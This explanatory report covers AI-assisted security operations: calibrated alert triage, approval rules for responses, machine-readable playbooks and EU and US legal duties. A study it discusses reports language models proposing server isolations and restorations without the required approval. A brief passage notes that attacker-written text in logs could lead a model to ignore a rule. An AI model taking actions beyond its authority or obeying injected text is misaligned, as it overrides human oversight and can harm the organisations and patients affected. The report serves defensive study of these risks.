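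Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed actions are useless and 10% of those, or three, pass. If half of the 70 good actions also pass, the operator sees 38 actions, of which about 8% are useless. If only a tenth of the good actions pass, the operator sees ten, of which 30% are useless. The guarantee holds in both cases because it limits only the share of useless actions that pass.

Retries further weaken the 5% limit, because it applies to a single attempt and the system keeps trying after it abstains until something passes. If every attempt produced a useless action with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 14% after three attempts and 40% after ten. Feedback should improve later attempts, but it also makes them less like the cases used to set the cut-off.

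Other methods, such as the one in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), aim to limit errors among the outputs that a system releases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a score that ranks errors well doesn't by itself certify the error rate of the selected answers.

A limit on the share of useless proposals forces the system to withhold some minimum share of its proposals. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for this minimum. If 30% of a system's proposals are useless, it must withhold at least (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 22% of all its proposals to reduce the useless share of the rest to 10%. This minimum assumes that the system withholds only useless proposals.

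Proving that the limit holds also takes data. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a designer who tries ten possible cut-offs needs at least 44 accepted cases, all correct, to be 90% confident that the error rate is within a 10% limit. By the same test, one error raises the minimum to 64 cases.

### Rare cases and the price of review

An overall guarantee can hide failures on rare cases. If 2% of alerts are attacks, a method can be right 90% of the time while missing every attack. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets. These included credit defaults, card fraud and truck breakdowns, but no SOC alerts. The conformal methods returned a set of possible labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With a single cut-off, the set included the true label for only 30.5% of the rare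 cases. Separate cut-offs for the rare and common classes raised this to 92.2%.

A change in the mix of cases can cause a similar problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that, after a moderate shift, a single cut-off for all cases exceeded the error limit for at least one group in 47% of trials.

In tests by Singh and colleagues, separate cut-offs raised the share of cases sent for human review from 12.5% to 38.3%. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss 10, the average cost of errors was 0.143 per case, compared with 0.340 for a simple cost threshold. Even if the reviewer is always right, this reduction outweighs the cost of the reviews only if each review costs less than 0.197 / 0.383 = 0.51, about half as much as a false alarm. The paper reports a 39% saving at a review cost of 0.5, but these averages imply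 a saving of only about 2%.

This break-even price makes abstaining hard to justify for alert triage, because most of the loss from a false alarm is the time spent reviewing it, and abstaining also requires a review. Abstaining is much easier to justify when the alternative is a disruptive response. A 20-minute review by an analyst does far less harm than needlessly isolating a hospital server.

### Error limits and how often the system acts

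A system can also meet an error limit by hardly ever acting. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, starts from the identity

overall risk = action rate × error rate among actions taken

Overall risk here is the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong, so a system that never acts meets any limit on it. If a vendor promises to keep overall risk below 5% and the system acts on 10% of cases, almost half of its actions can be wrong.

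Li therefore adds a minimum action rate to the certificate. With an overall risk of at most 5% and an action rate of at least 80%, the system acts correctly in at least 75% of cases, and at most 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25% of its actions are wrong. The designer checks the action rate by measuring it on a separate sample of cases and subtracting a margin for sampling error.

The tests used six open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to identify the attack technique behind alerts from three public datasets. The system acted only if exactly one technique passed a conformal cut-off, and otherwise left the alert to an analyst. Each model was tested on each dataset at four error limits, and 65 of these 72 combinations stayed within the limit in all five random splits of the data. At the 5% limit, the models correctly labelled an average of 83.4% of alerts without human help.

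These results are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because 12 of the 18 pairs of model and dataset met the 5% limit even when the model answered every alert. The task was also easy, since each dataset contained only two or three of the more than 600 techniques in the full catalogue, and Li removed all harmless traffic.

The worst case shows why the minimum action rate matters. On one dataset, Google's Gemma-2 9B kept its overall risk to 3.6%, well within the limit, by acting on only 9.9% of alerts. It was wrong on 36.3% of those. Li's certificate, which requires a minimum action rate of 50%, rejects this combination and one other, and passes the remaining 16.

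Relaxing the error limit didn't always increase automation, and it could leave an operator with fewer recommendations. When Li raised the limit from 5% to 20%, the share of alerts labelled correctly fell from 83.4% to 74.5%. A looser limit allows the method to leave out the true technique more often, so the method raises the score that every technique needs to pass. On some alerts no technique then passes, and the system abstains.

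### Attack types absent from the calibration data

All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. When Li applied cut-offs from one dataset to another, the overall risk stayed below 5% in all eight tests, but in one of them correct automation fell to 4.3% because the system passed nearly everything to analysts.

With a new type of attack, failure can be much more dangerous. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested models that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough reviewer. An attack that the first model closes gets no further examination. The researchers took seven families of attack and removed one at a time from the training data, the probability correction and the cut-offs. They then measured how many attacks from the missing family a conformal rule closed, when it should have closed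 no more than 5%:

| Model | Known families | Path traversal, when missing | Log4Shell, when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Clef | 3.5% | 9% | 3% |
| ModernBERT | 1.2% | 65% | 43% |
| Word-fragment model | 4.7% | 90% | 80% |

Path traversal attacks trick a website into opening files outside its permitted folders. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small language model, and the word-fragment model on the known attack families. Both did well on those families, but they closed most of the path traversal attacks when that family was left out of training. ModernBERT gave more than half of them a probability below 0.05 of being attacks, so an analyst checking its confidence would have had no warning.

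Jev and Clef are commercial models, released in autumn 2026, that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. Kisielewicz and colleagues didn't train them on the attacks, but the models' makers may have, since all seven attack families are public. Exploits published after the models' release provide better evidence. When each model was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic, Jev escalated all nine of these exploits and Clef escalated four of five. With only nine cases, Jev's true rate could be as low as 66%.

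Some of this apparent skill comes from recognising requests that look like they came from a scanning tool. When Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the attack in 62 exploit requests with a legitimate value, Jev still escalated 37% of them.

Disagreement between answers was a poor warning sign. The researchers asked each of these ready-made models the same question in four ways and escalated requests on which the answers varied or the score was high. For the same amount of harmless traffic, this method caught fewer attacks from missing families than the score alone. The measure differs from the consistency score of Hammar and colleagues, but the result is a reason to test any such score on unfamiliar attacks.

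The models performed worst on attacks that look like normal use. Even with a 5% limit, the conformal rule closed 23% of recent login-bypass exploits with Jev and 47% with Clef. A password reset request may contain nothing suspicious, and only the application's own records can show whether the sender was authorized to make it. A stolen password at the hospital poses the same problem, because the thief's login can look exactly like the doctor's.

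## Response procedures and authority to act

A system with good probabilities and sensible costs can still rank an action first that the operator isn't allowed to take. Isolating the hospital's server has the lowest expected cost if the theft could cost 1,000, but the operator may need a clinical manager's approval first.

### Who can authorise a response

An incident response policy usually states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, according to Nelson and colleagues. Senior leaders may keep the authority to decide on high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. If an outside firm runs the SOC, its contract should state whether it may switch off a service immediately to contain an attack.

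Software can have limited authority too. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of AI autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and matches them to tasks by complexity and risk. A hospital could similarly let software block a known malicious address, let an analyst disable an account, and let only a manager isolate a clinical server.

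Waiting for approval can change the ranking. With a possible loss of 1,000, isolating the server has an expected cost of 70 and disabling the account 80. If waiting for the manager lowers isolation's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.86, its expected cost rises to 82 and it drops to second place. The operator's best move may be to disable the account immediately while asking for permission to isolate the server, but a list of single actions doesn't include that combination.

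The hospital could shorten the wait by approving isolation in advance for stated conditions, such as a confirmed theft of records at night. It could also limit how long isolation lasts. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering whether a containment measure is an emergency fix for a few hours, a temporary one for two weeks or a permanent solution. A manager who would refuse open-ended isolation might agree to 30 minutes, so the option on the screen should state a duration.

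### Preserving evidence and essential services

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) set out procedures for US federal civilian agencies. Before containing an attack, responders should consider how each action would affect services and evidence, how long it would take and how completely it would work. If a machine needs forensic analysis, they should copy its memory and disk. They should wipe and reinstall it only after they have contained the attack, found every way the attacker could get back in and collected all the evidence.

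A ranked list can't easily show that one step must come before another. If "wipe the server" is ranked first and "copy the disk" second, an operator may treat them as alternatives and destroy the evidence. A designer can avoid this by offering a single option, "copy the memory and disk, then wipe the server", with a probability and a time estimate for the whole sequence. The time estimate matters because copying can take hours.

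Even watching an attacker may require approval. Some teams divert an attacker into a closed-off test system to gather more evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first, because delaying containment gives the attacker time to reach other systems. "Keep watching", the least disruptive option on the hospital's list, carries a similar risk.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend coordinating response plans with business continuity plans, which describe how to keep essential services running. The hospital might keep a read-only copy of patient records for doctors to use while the server is isolated. If the copy reduced the disruption cost of isolation from 40 to 10, the expected cost of isolation at a possible loss of 100 would fall from 43 to 13, just above the 12.5 for disabling the account. To rank the two options correctly, the system would need data on whether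 the copy was working that day.

### Industrial plants and guarded sites

In industrial plants, a wrong response can injure people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, gives voluntary guidance on AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

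The agencies suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management, the process for reviewing and approving changes. AI that directly influences the controls needs points where a person can step in, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The plant should also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

The guidance's detailed examples are about maintenance, and an ordinary change review could be too slow during an attack. Plants can avoid this delay by reviewing likely responses in advance. For example, isolating an infected controller might also stop a cooling pump, and engineers should find that out before an operator sees the option.

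The guidance counts door access and fire control systems as operational technology, so it is also relevant to AI advice in a physical security control room. Suppose an intruder alarm goes off in a warehouse, and an AI system recommends locking the loading bay, sending a guard to detain the intruder, or calling the police and following the intruder on camera, in that order. Locking the bay could trap workers in a fire. The site's guard orders, the written instructions for its guards, might forbid them to detain anyone or to use force except in self-defence. That would rule out the second option, however often it would end a break-in. The hospital's operator can phone a manager for permission, but the warehouse control room may have nobody who can lift the ban on force, particularly if the ban reflects the guards' training or the law.

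### Machine-readable playbooks

Software can check a proposed response against a playbook only if it can read the playbook. Many organisations keep their playbooks as prose in PDFs, internal wikis or emails, according to COSSAS, the project behind SOARCA, a tool that runs machine-readable playbooks. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 standard, defines a common machine-readable format.

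A CACAO playbook consists of steps that run in sequence or in parallel, with conditions such as "if" and "while", as OASIS explains. Each action has an agent, the person or system that carries it out, and a target. A simplified playbook for the hospital might run as follows:

1. The SOC's software saves the server's logs.
2. An analyst disables the account.
3. If the thief still has access, the clinical manager decides whether to isolate the server.
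4. If the manager agrees, the software isolates it.

The security company S4E converts the approval steps in its own playbooks into manual CACAO actions assigned to a person. A designer who does this also needs a condition like the one in step 4. Without it, the playbook might mark the approval step complete once the manager responds, and isolate the server even if the manager refused.

Organisations can sign CACAO playbooks digitally so that others can check who issued a playbook and whether anyone has altered it. A signature doesn't show that the contents are still correct. *From Legacy to Standard* covers using language models to convert older playbooks to CACAO. If a conversion dropped an approval step and the result was then signed, it would still pass the signature check.

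Official procedures also go out of date. CISA's 2021 playbooks follow the 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide, which NIST replaced in April 2025. The new edition still refers readers to CISA's playbooks as examples. The playbooks' advice on evidence remains sensible, but an AI system that cited the 2012 guide as current would be wrong. NIST has stopped publishing detailed response instructions in the guide because they change too often for a static document.

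### How often AI proposals break the rules

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI-proposed responses followed a SOC's rules. It gave two language models 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC and asked for a response plan for each incident. The models could choose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an address and restore a machine.

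One of the four rules required isolating a machine when there was clear evidence that an attacker had opened a remote command line on it. Another required collecting evidence before restoration. The other two required approval for isolation and for restoration. A separate program without a language model checked every plan.

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, no rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, rules in the prompt |
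|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Including the rules in the prompt helped GPT-5.2 slightly but made Claude perform much worse, and the overall pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment three times. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because it is in the prompt. Barbieri and colleagues recommend checking the finished plan.

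The percentages overstate the danger. All 466 violations were proposals for actions without recorded approval, and 431 of them were proposals to restore a machine. The models had to answer with a list of action names, so they couldn't write "restore the machine once the manager agrees". An analyst given such a plan could still have asked for approval before acting. None of the incidents triggered the other two rules, so the study can't show how often a model would wipe a machine before anyone had saved the evidence.

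The analysts' own responses broke no rules in any of the 200 incidents, but this is a weak basis for comparison because the researchers had no approval logs for the analysts and inferred approval from the kind of task each analyst had completed. An analyst who isolated a machine without asking anyone would have counted as compliant.

The checking program deleted all 466 unapproved actions without reducing the number of actions in the plans that analysts had also taken. This was almost guaranteed. Of the deletions, 431 were restorations, which never appeared in the analysts' records, so removing them couldn't lower that number. The other 35 were isolations, and the models proposed isolation exactly 35 times in cases where the analysts hadn't used it.

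### Three ways to build rules into a ranking

A designer can remove an option that breaks a rule, lower its score, or show it with the approval it needs.

| Method | What it hides from the operator | If the rule is out of date | If two rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | That the option exists | A useful option stays off the list and nobody notices | A required action, or every option, may disappear |
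| Lower its score | Why it ranks low | The option keeps the wrong rank | The penalties produce a rank that may follow neither rule |
| Mark the approval needed | Possibly how long approval will take | The operator may ask the wrong person | The operator sees both rules and has to resolve the conflict during the incident |

If the system removed isolation from the hospital's list, the operator would see only the other two options and have no reason to phone the manager, who might have approved isolation. In an example from Barbieri and colleagues, a plan to restore a machine becomes a plan to collect evidence only.

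Two of their rules may also conflict. If an attacker opened a remote command line and nobody had approved isolation, one rule would require isolation and another would forbid it. The program applies the approval rules last, so it would apparently add isolation to the plan and then delete it. The program can be set to refer unapproved actions to a person instead, but the researchers used deletion for their main results.

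Lowering an option's score because it needs approval can put the right option first for reasons the operator can't see. With a possible loss of 1,000, a penalty of 15 for needing approval would raise isolation's cost from 70 to 85 and rank it below disabling the account, which would cost 80. With a possible loss of 10,000, isolation would cost 340 before the penalty and disabling the account 755, so the penalty would not change the ranking. That is reasonable if the penalty represents the cost of waiting, but dangerous if it represents a ban, because sending a guard to use force would return to the top of the warehouse's list whenever the possible loss was large enough.

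The designer should also leave the outcome probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 0.20 from isolation's 0.90 would rank it below disabling the account, but the screen would then show 0.70, which is not isolation's chance of stopping the attack.

Marking the options gives the hospital's operator the most useful list:

| Rank | Response option | Chance of stopping an attack within an hour | Authority |
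|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate the server for 30 minutes | 0.90 | Clinical manager must approve |
| 2 | Disable the account | 0.75 | Operator can act now |
| 3 | Keep watching, with extra logging | 0.20 | Operator can act now |

The 0.90 applies only if isolation starts immediately and 30 minutes is long enough. The system would have to recalculate it if approval took time or the attack was likely to resume afterwards.

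A label can't stop a hurried operator from isolating the server, so the software that carries out the action should wait for the approval. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a similar separation for AI-written database searches. The AI plans a search, and a separate component checks it against policy, obtains human approval if the search is sensitive, and logs the result. The paper doesn't show that the design works in a live SOC, and a search changes much less than isolating a server does. It also advises treating attacker-written text in logs as evidence and never as instructions. Such text might cause a language model to ignore a rule, but it would be less likely to affect a separate program that checks only the proposed action.

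Marking options is therefore the best default when someone on duty can approve them. Removing options suits actions that nobody at the site may authorise, provided operators can still open a list of the removed options and the rule behind each one. Someone may then notice that a rule is out of date.

### What to record

A reviewer usually can't recreate the list by running the model again. Developers build randomness into most language models, as CISA notes, and the model or the rules may have changed since the incident. The system should therefore save:

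- the options shown, their order and their probabilities, with the result and deadline that each probability refers to;
- any options that a rule removed or moved down;
- the evidence available at the time;
- the versions of the model, the playbook and the rules;
- the operator's choice, the time and the reason;
- who approved or refused the action, and when the operator asked and got an answer;
- the action that followed and its result.

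CISA recommends giving the AI system its own identity in the logs so that a reviewer can distinguish its decisions from those of people and other software. Nelson and colleagues advise protecting response records from alteration. They also advise restricting access to the records, which may identify users or describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

The operator's reason is easy to leave out of the record, but it can change how the operator's choice should be interpreted. One operator may disable the account because isolation seems excessive, and another because the clinical manager didn't answer the phone. Only the second case points to a problem with the approval process.

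## Legal duties when an operator follows a recommendation

A response can be unlawful even if a manager approved it. In the EU, the AI Act regulates some of the systems that recommend responses, and data protection law restricts automated decisions about people. Other EU and US laws require organisations to report serious incidents within hours or days. Most of these duties fall on the operator's employer or the system's supplier, and few fall on the operator personally.

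### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a lift, and others because Annex III lists their use. The Annex III entry closest to security operations covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry does not include hospitals, so it would not cover the system in the hospital example.

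Most tools that advise a security operations center (SOC) fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to software that monitors a power grid's computer networks for intruders and alerts security staff, but they treat cameras, radar and drone controls that protect the perimeter of an electricity site as high-risk. Two operators at the same power company could therefore work under different rules, depending on whether they monitor its networks or its perimeter.

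The draft also treats a system as high-risk under this entry only if a national government has designated its user a "critical entity". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same system falls outside the entry when a company without that status uses it. A designated company does not have to tell its supplier about the designation and can instead require compliance in the contract.

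Other examples in the draft are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. A ranked list of responses in a grid control room would fit either description.

The cybersecurity exclusion may also not cover a tool that can cause physical harm, even if its maker sells it purely for cybersecurity. For example, a SOC tool might recommend isolating an infected controller, and doing so might stop a cooling pump. The tool's purpose is cybersecurity, but under the Act a safety component can also be one whose failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that test and restated it in a new paragraph of Article 6 of the Act. The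 exclusion is in a recital, which can't override an article, so the tool may be high-risk. The requirement that an operator approve the isolation would help the maker's case, but no court has settled the point.

The Commission published its draft in May 2026, two months before that amendment. A companion document, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

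### Systems that judge workers or identify people

Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. This probably includes software that scores each employee's likelihood of stealing data, and tools that use the SOC's own records to rate how quickly and how well its analysts respond. Software that looks for stolen passwords doesn't fall into this category merely because the accounts belong to employees.

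The European Commission reads "decision" broadly in this entry, including cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system. It excludes everyday operational choices that don't materially change a worker's rights. Locking an employee out for an hour while analysts investigate would normally be excluded. For people who work through online platforms, the Commission's draft treats a permanent account suspension as comparable to dismissal, and says long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects.

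Physical security systems that fall under Annex III usually do so because they use biometrics. Facial recognition that picks people out of a camera feed without their active participation is generally high-risk, but a door sensor that people knowingly use to identify themselves is not, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's draft gives an example close to ranked response advice, in which a camera system at a concert is used to infer the crowd's mood from faces, voices and movements, and the organisers send more guards to any area that is turning aggressive. The draft classes this as emotion recognition, which is high-risk. Using emotion recognition on employees at work is prohibited except for medical or safety reasons.

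A supplier whose system falls under Annex III can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that gives ranked advice would be unlikely to qualify, because the draft excludes systems that score or rank material for a decision and treats a specific recommendation on a case as more than preparation. A system that profiles people can never qualify.

### What applies in December 2026

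None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will not apply to a system already in use by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

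One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

Every organisation that uses AI at work, including a SOC whose tools are not high-risk, already has a lighter duty to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". The original text required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Teaching analysts what the number beside each option means would be a sensible way to comply.

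### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or override that output, and stop the system. A supplier of a ranked list would have to at least explain what each probability predicts and let the operator choose none of the options.

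Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", which the EU AI Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legal dispute is about whether anyone can enforce the duty and whether awareness would be enough to counter the bias.

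Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual doesn't achieve this if it changes nothing, even if the supplier can't control what operators think. On their reading, evidence that operators were biased could count against the supplier.

That evidence would be hard to get. One wrong decision rarely proves bias, because a careful operator can also make a mistake. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would mostly depend on psychologists who review the conditions of work, the training and the records. For example, if an operator approved forty isolations, each within two seconds, an expert could reasonably doubt that the operator had read the evidence.

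A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Sometimes it can find out, as when the asset database would have shown that a suspicious machine was an authorised scanner. Showing that an operator should have disabled a hospital account instead of isolating a server is much harder, because nobody saw what disabling the account would have done.

The duty to make operators aware of automation bias may also fall on the wrong party. Article 14 of the EU AI Act places it only on suppliers, who control the screen, but the operator's employer controls workload, shifts and training, which can all affect the bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the awareness duty can plausibly be read into Article 26, at least for causes the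 employer controls. An explicit duty would be clearer, since hiring a second night-shift analyst may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

The Act also doesn't mention the opposite error, which is rejecting good advice. A supplier worried about Article 14 might design a screen that encourages operators to reject advice, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that such overcorrection has its own drawbacks. An operator who refuses to isolate a server during a real attack can do as much harm as one who isolates it needlessly. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI, which would let the required measures change with the evidence. Article 14 won't apply to most SOC tools, however, because they aren't high-risk systems.

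### When a probability counts as a decision

Data protection law has no such exclusion for cybersecurity. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions security as a possible reason for such a law, but the organisation still needs a law that authorises the decision.

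In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it less safe for an organisation to rely on an operator clicking "approve" to avoid Article 22 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay. The applicant was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA about the calculation. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

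The court disagreed. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, and that it affected the applicant significantly, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Producing a probability is therefore itself an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract with the person. Under a narrower reading, the applicant could get no explanation from SCHUFA, which officially made no decision, or from the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated.

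Security advice differs from a credit score in two ways. First, SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, while the hospital's 0.75 is the estimated probability that disabling an account will stop an attack, probably by someone other than the account holder. A 0.95 probability that a named employee is stealing files is much closer to a credit score. Second, SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while a hospital that runs the system on its own logs both produces the number and acts on it. The hospital could less easily claim that someone else made the decision, but it remains open how far the "draws strongly" test applies within a single organisation.

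Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly, as testing the whole process and not only who has formal authority. They argue that a company could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A hospital would have a stronger case that Article 22 does not apply if its operators had the time, evidence and authority to reject the top option, and its records showed that they sometimes did.

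### Disabling an account and barring a visitor

Suppose software disables the hospital employee's account at 02:00 and an analyst restores it at 03:00. The decision was fully automated, but an hour without access is unlikely to affect the employee as much as a refused loan would. The effect would be more serious if the account stayed locked for three weeks and the employee lost pay, or if managers used the system's score to begin disciplinary action.

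The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that losing access to the work significantly affected the drivers. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping automatic lockouts short and having someone hear the employee's side before extending one.

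Whether barring a visitor is a significant decision depends on the consequences. A delivery driver who is turned away from a warehouse but gets in ten minutes later by showing identification has lost little. A contractor banned from the only site where they work may lose their income. Other cases fall in between and are harder to judge, such as a hospital refusing entry to a patient's relative for a day. Nobody has set a number of hours at which a refusal becomes significant.

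Stricter rules apply if the system recognises the visitor's face. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids significant automated decisions based on biometric data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Other parts of the GDPR restrict facial recognition even when a person makes the decision. In 2021 Spain's data protection agency fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using facial recognition to look for people whom courts had banned from its shops.

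A person subject to an automated decision can also ask how the organisation reached it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain how the system used the person's data in terms the person can understand, and that providing only a formula isn't enough. An employer that can report only that the model's output was 0.95 would have trouble meeting this requirement.

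### Reporting deadlines during an incident

While operators are choosing a response, legal deadlines may already be running. The main rules are these:

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
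| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Banks and other financial firms | Classifying the incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident; further reports follow |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Becoming aware of a data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days |
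| CIRCIA, a US law of 2022 | Critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |

CISA published a proposed rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in April 2024, then moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect, so they need to check its status in the official register and not plan around the proposed text.

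In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's breach-reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. That proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules but does not change the GDPR deadline.

### How a probability affects the clock

The GDPR doesn't state how sure an organisation must be before it is "aware" of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers an organisation aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first. The hospital's 0.30 would probably not be enough by itself, but it would be a good reason to investigate at once.

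Suppose the alarm sounds at 02:00 on Monday, and at 05:00 an analyst confirms that someone has copied patient files. If the incident is significant, the NIS2 early warning is due by 05:00 on Tuesday. The fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR report are due by 05:00 on Thursday. If the analyst had the proof at 02:00 but waited for the system's score to rise, a regulator could count the deadlines from 02:00.

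The system's cut-offs can't replace this judgement. The 1/11 threshold for escalating an alert, for example, reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and has no bearing on when the hospital counts as aware under the law.

A wrong probability can matter more than a late one. If the system gives a real theft a probability of 0.03, the SOC may close the alert and discover the theft six weeks later. The 72-hour reporting period would normally start at that discovery, so the hospital might still report on time. But regulators expect organisations to be able to detect and investigate breaches promptly, and could treat the closed alert as a security failure in its own right.

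Overstating the probability does less harm under the EU rules, because an organisation can correct an early report. NIS2 also provides that notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability. The SEC's rule requires public disclosure, so a mistaken report could move the share price. The reporting period starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, but it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

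### How a response affects what must be reported

Stopping an attack doesn't remove the duty to report it. Isolation may cut off an intruder within the hour, but by then the intruder may have read the files. NIS2 also covers incidents that are "capable of" causing severe disruption, so an attack that operators stop in time can still be reportable. Similarly, the SEC's staff say that a company that has paid a ransom and recovered its data still has to decide whether the incident was material.

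Destroying evidence can increase what an organisation has to report. If a hospital wipes a breached server before copying its logs, it may never learn which files the thief opened. It would then struggle to show that the theft was unlikely to put patients at risk, and might have to notify the regulator, and perhaps every patient, even if the thief took only ten records.

A response can help make an incident reportable. Under DORA's detailed rules, one threshold for a major incident is more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function. A bank that isolates a payment server for three hours crosses that threshold through its own action. This alone doesn't make the incident major, but it can if the incident also crosses another threshold, such as the number of customers affected. The ranked list would need to include the expected downtime for the operator to anticipate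 this.

In a false alarm, the hospital's own isolation might be the only harm. The European Data Protection Board counts even a temporary loss of access to critical patient data as a possible risk to patients, because a hospital might have to cancel operations. It is unclear whether a deliberate but mistaken isolation is therefore a "breach of security". A cautious hospital would record the reasons for the isolation and take legal advice before deciding not to report.

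### Who answers for a bad response

No widely reported judgment concerns an AI-ranked list of security responses. The closest cases involve ordinary alerts, outside contractors and facial recognition. In most of them, the organisation that acted, or failed to act, was held responsible for the result.

Britain's data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025 over a theft of 6.6 million people's data. Capita's tools raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but its staff took 58 hours to quarantine the infected machine, against a target of one hour. A company that ignored a correct recommendation to isolate a machine could face similar questions from the regulator.

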